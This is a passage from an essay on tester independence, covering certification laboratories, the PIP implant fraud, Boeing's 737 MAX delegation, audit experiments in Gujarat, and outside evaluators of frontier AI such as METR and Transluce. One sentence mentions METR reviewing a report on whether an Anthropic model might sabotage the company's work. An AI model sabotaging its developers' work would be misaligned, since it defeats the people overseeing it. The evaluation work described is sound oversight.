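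In October 2011 OSHA announced that it intended to refuse to renew Curtis-Straus's recognition, partly because OSHA lacked the staff to keep track of everything Wendel owned. Wendel sold the last of its Legrand shares in June 2013, but by then it had bought into other manufacturers, including a maker of industrial bakery equipment. OSHA finally renewed the laboratory's recognition in April 2014, but said the laboratory was still not free of commercial and financial pressure. Curtis-Straus had to pay an outside contractor to check whether its clients or their components had any connection with Wendel. Neither Curtis-Straus nor its immediate parent could share board members with Wendel or Bureau Veritas.

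The laboratory had applied for renewal in June 2004, so the process took almost ten years. It kept its recognition throughout, because OSHA's rules extend recognition until a final decision. A strict rule offers little protection if the regulator takes that long to decide whether a laboratory has broken it. OSHA's account gives no sign that Curtis-Straus ever passed a bad product for Wendel's benefit, and a director of its parent said the laboratory had certified nothing for any company Wendel owned.

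OSHA had found an earlier case much easier. When Intertek's parent company bought a small manufacturer of one type of laboratory equipment, OSHA forbade Intertek to test that manufacturer's products or those of any other affiliated manufacturer. The condition worked because anyone could see whether Intertek was obeying it.

OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019) replaced the old policy. The regulation still requires a laboratory to be "completely independent", but a laboratory now satisfies this by meeting two standards, ISO/IEC 17065 and its counterpart for laboratories, along with some extra requirements. The laboratory must identify each risk to its impartiality and either remove the risk or control it well enough that a reasonable person would still trust the laboratory.

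This rule is more realistic for an industry in which large groups own many laboratories, and OSHA does not have to trace every shareholding. It also relies more on laboratories to judge themselves. Some of the extra requirements are stricter than the international standard. Laboratories must have contracts that let them enter a client's factory without notice and take samples from production or stock, and their staff may not help redesign a product that fails.

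### When the manufacturer owns the laboratory

After companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them for lead paint, Congress required manufacturers to have third-party laboratories test children's products. A manufacturer can use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has formally approved the laboratory's protections against undue influence. CPSC's *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) calls such a laboratory "firewalled".

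A manufacturer doesn't have to own the whole laboratory for these rules to apply. A 10 per cent stake is enough, and so is the power to hire or dismiss the laboratory's staff or set their pay. CPSC can approve the laboratory only if it finds that consumers would be at least as well protected as they would be by an independent one. The laboratory must also have procedures that meet three conditions:

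- they protect its test results from undue influence by the manufacturer or anyone else with an interest;
- CPSC hears immediately of any attempt to hide or influence a result;
- staff can report such attempts to CPSC in confidence.

The laboratory has to show CPSC its written policies, training records, and charts of who reports to whom. The charts matter because a policy against interference means little if the person who decides a chemist's pay is also responsible for getting the toys into shops on time.

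Manufacturers have duties too, even when they use an outside laboratory. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *16 C.F.R. § 1107.24*, a manufacturer's officials must state in writing that undue influence is unacceptable, and the relevant staff must take training and sign a statement that they did. CPSC's *Audit Requirements for Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2012) also requires laboratories of every kind to undergo periodic audits to keep their status.

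Mattel was among the first to benefit. In August 2009 CPSC approved several of Mattel's laboratories, two years after the company recalled about two million toys over lead paint. Small toymakers, who had to pay outside laboratories, thought this was unfair. But Mattel could reasonably argue that a company making so many toys can afford better equipment and test more often than a laboratory that sees a few samples a year.

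Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the recall rates or test errors of firewalled and independent laboratories. The lack of a well-known scandal is mildly reassuring, but successful interference might never become public. It is also easy to keep a company laboratory honest about lead content, because CPSC can buy the same toy in a shop and test it again. The arrangement would be riskier where only the manufacturer had the product or the equipment to test it.

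### Does any rule exclude a co-author?

ISO/IEC 17065 and the American rules for workplace equipment and children's products regulate who tests a company against the criteria and how the company treats the tester. None of them bars a company from certification because it helped write the criteria.

A certifier must accept all applicants whose products fall within its field, so turning a company away for serving on a drafting committee might break the rule against discrimination. IECEx's checklist allows a certifier to refuse a client for fundamental reasons, but its examples are illegal activity and repeated failure to comply with the requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations expects industry groups to contribute to the test standards that workplace laboratories use, alongside consumers, users and public authorities.

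The tester may also have helped write the criteria. ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certifier to name someone responsible for certain jobs, including "development of certification requirements".

| | Certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 | Workplace laboratory under OSHA | Firewalled laboratory under CPSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the manufacturer's staff run the tests? | Yes, if the certifier can justify its confidence in the results | Yes, if the laboratory checks their competence and reviews the results | Yes, in the manufacturer's own laboratory |
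| Who declares that the product complies? | The certifier | The laboratory | The manufacturer, relying on the laboratory's tests |
| Can a manufacturer own part of the tester? | Yes, with separate staff | Yes, if the laboratory controls the risk | Yes, with CPSC's approval |
| Who should hear about pressure? | The impartiality committee, then the authorities or accreditor | OSHA, through audits and complaints | CPSC, immediately and in confidence |
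| Can a co-author's product pass? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One clause limits what a co-author can do after the standard is written. Any explanation of how a standard applies in a certification scheme must come from impartial people with the necessary technical knowledge, and the certifier must show it to anyone who asks. A similar rule at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers would have disqualified T. R. Hardin from answering the letter he had helped draft about Hydrolevel's boiler cutoff.

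Another clause requires the certifier to resolve any known difference between its own understanding of the standard and the client's before testing begins. The company could use that discussion to press its own reading, because a client that wrote the disputed sentence will be hard to contradict and no one else has to be present.

### The implants that nobody opened

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants in dozens of countries. Its approved design used medical silicone from an American supplier. For years PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone. About 300,000 women received PIP implants. A British government review in 2012 found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

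European law relied on private certifiers authorised by governments, known as notified bodies, to assess such implants, rather than having a government agency approve them. PIP hired one of these certifiers, TÜV Rheinland, which from 1997 assessed PIP's quality system, its written procedures for design, purchasing, production and inspection. When implants moved into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design file. It then had to visit periodically to check that PIP was following the approved system.

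The file described an implant with the approved silicone, so examining the file could not reveal the fraud. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide everything related to the unapproved gel before the auditors came. The auditors never tested an implant or looked at PIP's business records.

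After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, inspectors from the French medical products regulator went to the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved silicone. A criminal court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Her lawyers argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the approved gel for the implants it sold. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court said that national law determined when a notified body had to compensate patients, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June.

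Other courts were less favourable to TÜV Rheinland. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, Germany's highest civil court held that a notified body could in principle be liable for harm to patients, and sent the case back for a new hearing. French courts disagreed with one another for years, until the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has always said that it too was a victim of the fraud.

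The rules about independence are hard to blame for this failure. TÜV Rheinland did not own PIP or design its implants, and no court found that it knew about the gel. It may have been reluctant to annoy a paying client with surprise visits, but there is no proof of that. The criteria are also hard to blame, since they required the approved silicone.

The weak rule in the European directive was the one on inspection, which said that a notified body "may" arrive unannounced and "may" test products. TÜV Rheinland could therefore do neither and still claim that it had followed the law. The directive also didn't require anyone to compare purchases of silicone with the number of implants sold. The implant maker PIP ignored its own obligation to make what it had described in the file. Unannounced factory visits were not a new remedy, since UL had used them in its label service in the early twentieth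 century.

Surprise visits might have caught PIP, because it needed time to clear the gel away. In 2013 the European Commission recommended at least one every three years. A regulation adopted in 2017 made them compulsory, but only once every five years. For the riskiest devices, the certifier must now also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities purchased match the quantities sold. That check takes little effort, and PIP would have found it very hard to pass without also forging invoices.

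### Boeing's employees as the regulator's deputies

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor on the outside of the plane. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

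The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but delegates much of the work. From 2009 it authorised a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing to judge, on its behalf, whether parts of a design met federal requirements. Boeing managed and paid them, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised the unit. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

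The FAA let Boeing's staff decide whether its planes complied, which OSHA would not have accepted for a workplace toaster. The FAA's defence is that only Boeing has enough people who understand its planes. The system also had a good record, as no passenger had died in a US airline accident for nine years until 2018. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the delegated work itself would take 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. But taking back only the most dangerous decisions would cost far less.

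Federal rules already required Boeing to keep other duties and "other interference" from affecting the unit's work. The House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the 523 unit members who answered, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Many of the people acting for the regulator were therefore worried about reporting pressure from their employer, though the survey doesn't show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS.

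The severity rating for MCAS was a more direct cause. FAA requirements do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within about four seconds, and that rating allowed the software to depend on one sensor. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the situation catastrophic. Several members of the delegated unit knew about the result. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, although it was not clear that any regulation required them to.

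The requirement was sensible, but how strictly it applied depended on how dangerous the manufacturer thought the failure was, so an optimistic assumption had much the same effect as a lax criterion. This is a particular danger when the company supplies the risk assessment that determines which tests it must pass.

Boeing also gave MCAS more power late in the design and extended it to lower speeds. The inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training did not. In a January 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

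All three kinds of failure occurred here. No clear rule required Boeing's delegated staff to pass on alarming test results, or required the FAA to check Boeing's assumptions about pilots before delegating the decision. The rule against interference was weak because it relied on Boeing to police itself. Boeing also admitted that its staff ignored the most basic requirement, to tell the regulator the truth.

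### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but reduced the company's control over the delegated staff. The FAA now has to approve each of them individually and assign them its own safety advisers. The delegated staff may contact the FAA directly, and the company can be fined if a supervisor harasses or interferes with them.

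Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the plane's controls without the pilot's command, and report later changes to it. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the decision on whether the design complies. This check is probably the most valuable change, because it would have applied to the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, whether or not anyone at Boeing felt under pressure.

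The new protections resemble those for firewalled toy laboratories and have the same weakness, which is that the company still sets the testers' pay. Members of Boeing's unit can now contact the FAA about a dangerous design. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for interference. It also found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to lay off first.

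## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

It matters a good deal, at least when someone also checks the tester's work. In an experiment in western India, auditors whom factories had neither chosen nor paid were about 80 per cent less likely to report illegal pollution as legal. But outsiders also repeated some of the auditors' measurements, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Studies of car inspections, suppliers' factories and bond ratings mostly support the same conclusion, though their evidence is weaker.

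### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000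 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, starting in 2009. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

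- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

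Near the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants still under the old system, which let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, and put 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent over the limit. A figure just under the limit was convenient to invent because it kept the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously good.

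Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 per cent under the new one. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system. Better auditors joining the experiment therefore can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the new system still reported more dust and soot readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

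### Did the plants clean up?

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could be chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including those plants' records of earlier violations.

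The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. An honest report seems to have changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator's records show that when its inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent when pollution was above ten times the limit.

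Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, because the estimates depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does and leave out some of the cost of reducing it.

### Which change made the difference?

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, but there is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible for them at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump.

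The evidence that the repeat measurements helped is weaker. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately if a college had recently rechecked one of the plants they audited. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or of payment from a central fund.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. An auditor who was paid a fixed fee but still chosen by the plants would want a reputation for leniency, because plants could choose someone else next year. An assigned auditor whom nobody checked could take a bribe, or save money by making up the readings. This reasoning is persuasive, and it means the experiment is poor evidence for adopting just one of the changes. A government that set up a central fund but let companies choose their testers could not expect the same results as in Gujarat.

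### Garages that compete for customers

New York State's car inspections show what can happen when the government fixes the fee but the client still chooses the tester. Private garages inspect cars' emissions for a set price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by making the test easier. Most of them also make money from repairs.

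*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car inspections at 11,423 New York stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on how the analysis adjusted for the cars and the neighbourhood. Because 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, this amounts to roughly one or two extra passes for every hundred cars that should fail. The first competitor had about three times this effect.

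The researchers did not decide where garages opened, so areas with more garages could have differed in some other way. But two findings fit leniency better than the obvious alternatives. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby. Competition also made no measurable difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

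Competition raised the pass rate for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on newer cars. The inspector plugs into the car's computer, which stores any faults it has detected. A mechanic can erase the faults, but the computer then needs some driving before all its checks are ready again. The rules let the older cars pass with two checks unready and the newer cars with only one, which makes it harder to get a newer car through by erasing its faults.

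The study shows that testers become more lenient when their clients can leave more easily. This weakens the case for relying on competition to keep laboratories honest, since the client often isn't the one a false pass would harm. The study doesn't compare independent testers with dependent ones, because all the customers chose their own garage.

### What is a returning customer worth?

A rough calculation shows why a garage might risk its licence for a customer who pays $11. It assumes that the garage cares only about money. Let *n* be the number of cars it falsely passes in a year, *d* the fall in the chance that a customer returns after failing, and *v* the yearly profit from a returning customer. Let *q* be the chance that the state revokes the garage's licence that year, and *C* what the garage would lose if it did. Leniency pays if

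*n* × *d* × *v* > *q* × *C*.

Bennett and colleagues found that 42 per cent of cars came back to the same station the following year, and that failing made an owner 11 per cent less likely to return. If that is a proportional drop, *d* is about 4.6 percentage points. In their example, a car needs $2,200 of service and repairs a year, on which a garage typically makes a 50 per cent margin, so *v* is $1,100. If the garage falsely passes 20 cars a year, an invented number, it gains about $1,000 a year from being lenient.

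New York revoked 66 inspection licences in 2010, or about 0.6 per cent of the stations in the study. The table shows how much losing its licence would have to cost a garage for honesty to be more profitable.

| Yearly chance of losing the licence | Loss needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | $170,000 |
| 2% | $51,000 |
| 5% | $20,000 |
| 20% | $5,000 |

A garage that cheats regularly is more likely to lose its licence than the average garage, so the first row probably overstates the temptation. The calculation also assumes that returning customers have all their servicing done at the same place, and it leaves out the repair work a garage can win by failing a car. But it counts only one year of a customer's business. The exact amounts matter less than how quickly the required loss falls as detection becomes more likely.

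Random assignment lowers the other side of the inequality. If the client can't choose the tester, *d* is close to zero and there is no future business to protect. But the Gujarat auditors could still save money by skipping the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting the plants, taking proper samples and analysing them cost about 26,000 rupees per audit. The most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate ones, so the bonus alone would not have covered that cost. Reporting had also improved in the first year, before accuracy affected anyone's pay. The auditors were probably afraid of losing future assignments or their certification, and some may have preferred to do honest work once the fee covered it.

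The temptation also grows with *v*. Underwriters Laboratories, with its tens of thousands of clients, could risk losing almost any one of them. A tester that depends on one client for half its income would have to face a much larger penalty, or a much higher chance of being caught, for honesty to be in its financial interest.

### Inspecting a supplier's factory

Many large companies require their suppliers to meet standards on working conditions, and send auditors to check. The buyer pays for some audits and the supplier pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did.

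This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the payer at random. A supplier that pays for its own audit might also run a better factory. And a count of reported violations doesn't show how many the auditor missed, while the repeat measurements in Gujarat did. Missed violations can be deadly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified weeks earlier. Some of them couldn't escape because the emergency exits were locked and the windows were barred, which clearly breached the standard the auditors were supposed to check.

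Audit teams also found fewer violations when they had less experience or training, were all men, or included someone who had audited the factory before. Changing who pays would leave these problems in place. An auditor who returns each year poses a familiarity threat and may also keep looking for the same faults and miss new ones.

There is also a drawback to replacing auditors often. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments lasting more than a year may be better where an auditor needs a long time to understand the client, as in financial accounting. Testing a complex product involves the same choice between a tester who knows it well and one who is new to it. A sensible compromise might be to keep some experienced people on the team while replacing others, though none of these studies tested that.

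### When Standard and Poor's began charging issuers

A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower that issues the bond wants a high grade so that it can borrow more cheaply. Standard and Poor's (S&P), one of the largest rating agencies, charged investors for its ratings until 1974 and then began charging the issuers. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*).

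Jiang and colleagues could compare S&P with Moody's because both agencies rated many of the same bonds. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. In the published version of the study, the researchers report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, either because they were likely to bring in higher fees or because their credit quality was lower. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously have produced that pattern.

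Higher ratings can still be more accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after Moody's and S&P began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that investors paid. S&P's earlier ratings may therefore have been too harsh.

Both findings could be right. An agency might learn more about every borrower once borrowers became its clients, and still give the most valuable ones generous ratings. The dispute makes bond ratings a much less certain case than Gujarat, where the colleges could measure the same pollution again within days. Nobody can measure a borrower's chance of default directly, and a single default doesn't prove that a good rating was wrong.

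Other research on ratings supports the idea that client size matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The agencies disagreed more when the issuer-paid one probably had more business at stake.

### Would it help if investors paid?

Charging the people who rely on a rating doesn't always remove the conflict of interest, because they can also have a stake in the result. An investor who already owns a bond, for example, would like its rating to go up. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found signs that investor-paid ratings are biased towards the positions their clients hold. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better at spotting a doubtful rating. The study describes its evidence as preliminary.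 People who rely on a rating are suitable payers only if they want it to be accurate, as fire insurers did when they had to set a premium.

In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, an essay on his own website, Lucas (2023) argues that removing issuers' fees alone would not make ratings more accurate. He accepts that there is ample evidence of "rating shopping", in which issuers look for the agency that will give them the highest grade and agencies inflate their ratings to win the business. But he argues that removing this pressure does not by itself give an agency a reason to work hard. The Gujarat experiment supports him, since it paid for accuracy and checked the results as well as taking the choice of auditor away from the plants.

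### What restrains a tester paid by its client?

Defenders of client-paid testing usually argue first that testers have a reputation to protect. A rating is worth buying only if investors believe it, so no single fee should be worth the damage from a dishonest rating. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a paper on credit ratings, describes this argument but cites several studies that found ratings depended on who paid.

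In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this incentive was not enough to prevent many false readings. They think reputation works better when there are only a few testers, each with a lot to lose. But the American rating agencies were few and famous, and their ratings were still unreliable before the financial crisis of 2008. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), many observers still doubt that the threat of reputational damage or regulatory penalties is enough to deter the agencies from inflating ratings.

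Reputation also works only if people find out about mistakes, as the faulty circuit breakers showed. Investors eventually find out when a borrower defaults, but the neighbours of a polluting factory may never learn that an auditor made up a number.

Liability could help by raising *C*, the cost of being caught. Large enough damages can make up for a low chance of detection if the tester expects to pay them. But courts are slow. Paris judges found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the French breast implants in 2021, eleven years after inspectors discovered the fraud. The managers who decided how thoroughly to inspect the factory may have expected to leave their jobs before any judgment. None of the studies described here measures how much the threat of a lawsuit changes a tester's behaviour, so the case for liability rests mainly on theory.

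Professional rules have a mixed record. Gujarat already had certification, limits on repeat audits and severe penalties for cheating, and auditors still falsified more than a quarter of the readings. The regulator had the power to punish them but rarely had the evidence, because it didn't repeat their measurements. The rules might have worked much better with the checks the experiment added. Research on accountants and doctors can't settle whether such rules would work in a new profession like AI evaluation, because an AI evaluator has no comparable licence to lose.

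### Government testers have their own problems

A government tester doesn't need to win the company's business, but its tests may still be lax or incompetent. Gujarat's High Court created the private audits in 1996 because people thought the state's own inspections were failing. The regulator then barely read the audit reports, which it considered too inaccurate to use. Industry groups went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but they lost.

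Public inspectors can also become lenient without being paid to. Short and colleagues cite research showing that government inspectors differ widely in how they apply the same rules, and that long relationships with the companies they inspect lead to milder penalties. Inspectors with more experience may overlook a minor violation because they have learned to tell what is dangerous. An outsider would struggle to tell whether this is good judgement or the start of an overly comfortable relationship.

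Private testers can have better equipment and more staff than the government, which can then spend its limited money on rechecking a sample of their work. The Gujarat experiment did something close to this, using engineering colleges to repeat the measurements. The colleges were not government bodies, but they had no business with the plants to protect, because they were certified for a different class of plants.

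### Testers changed, but the criteria stayed the same

These studies compare ways of choosing, paying or checking testers, while the companies face the same criteria. The plants in both halves of the Gujarat experiment had to meet the same limits for the same pollutants. The colleges measured those pollutants too, so they could catch an auditor who lied about one of them but could not detect a dangerous chemical missing from the list.

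Duflo and colleagues considered whether regulators had set the limits to suit the plants. If regulators had chosen a level that most plants could just meet, many honest readings would fall right below it. The colleges' readings did not cluster there, so this could not explain the auditors' figures. However, this finding doesn't show who influenced the limits or whether they were strict enough to protect people.

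The car inspections show how the criteria and the tester's incentives can interact. Bennett and colleagues describe a University of California, Riverside, experiment in which researchers erased the stored faults from failing cars. When the rules allowed two unready checks, half of the cars could pass before the warning light came back on. Allowing only one unready check halved that opportunity. So a company that persuaded a committee to accept a more generous allowance would make it easier for a lenient tester to help it, even if the allowance had a legitimate technical reason.

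Stricter criteria can also achieve less than expected when testers have room to manipulate the result. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state tightened its emissions standard for cars. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect. The criteria changed while the inspectors kept their discretion, so the study complements the Gujarat experiment. But it compares a looser standard with a tighter one, so it doesn't measure the effect of letting industry help write the standard.

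None of these studies varies who wrote the criteria, so they can't show how much harm co-authorship does or whether an independent tester makes up for it. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar products judged against criteria drafted with and without their makers' help, and count the dangerous products that passed each set of criteria. That might be possible for household appliances, where there are many products and someone records the injuries. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so there may never be enough cases to compare.

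## How independent are the organisations that test frontier AI today?

Outside testers of frontier AI mostly seem free to reach their own conclusions, but the companies decide whether to give them access to the models and often which evidence they can publish. Some testers take no money from AI companies, which puts them in a better position than the auditors whom factories in Gujarat used to hire. However, a company can still withdraw their access, much as a factory could drop its auditor.

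### METR

The best-known tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It tests what AI systems can do without human help, and reviews companies' own reports on the risks of their models. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

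METR says it accepts no funding from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. In August 2026 it announced raising $71 million in six months. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation among its donors, along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded research on AI risk.

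OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to models and tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model). METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would also take away resources for METR's other work. METR doesn't depend on repeat customers for income, as New York's garages do, but it does need the companies to keep giving it access.

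Testing organisations can give up a company's money more easily than their social ties to its staff. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that accountants' rules would probably require METR to step aside. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

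METR's published work is the best evidence of its independence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report by Anthropic on whether its Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and found the evidence generally clear. Two months later, METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

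For the second review, METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic gave it much deeper access later in the year, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. One episode can't show how other companies would react, and Anthropic may have thought that cutting ties with a critic would hurt its reputation more than the criticism did.

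### Testers with other sources of money

Transluce, another nonprofit, has a looser rule on donations. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, who gave as individuals and put no restrictions on how the money was used. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. The policy also allows it to charge developers for evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, but it had not charged any developer when the policy was last updated.

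Anthropic can't withdraw its employees' donations, and the donors may care more about safety than about their employer's reputation. But any donors who own Anthropic shares could lose money if a report damages the company. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures so readers can judge for themselves.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees this as part of a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if an oil company's investors paid for the group that inspected it. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

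Many of these donors give money because they think AI is dangerous, so the comparison with oil is a little unfair. Their influence might make evaluators too alarmed instead of too lenient. It could also affect which dangers anyone looks for, much as the fire insurers behind UL overlooked the dangers of asbestos. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which belongs to the same forum of evaluators as Transluce, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

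Commercial evaluators have investors as well as clients. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. If Anthropic still has its stake, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work.

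Evaluators that work under contract also need to please their clients. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised this conflict in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies, made worse by a lack of uniform rules.

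### What can a tester publish?

A company can let a tester draw its own conclusions and still keep readers from seeing the evidence. When METR published its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, it left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", among other things. Sato said in reply to an online question that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

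For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could read the models' chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, none of the companies had editorial control.

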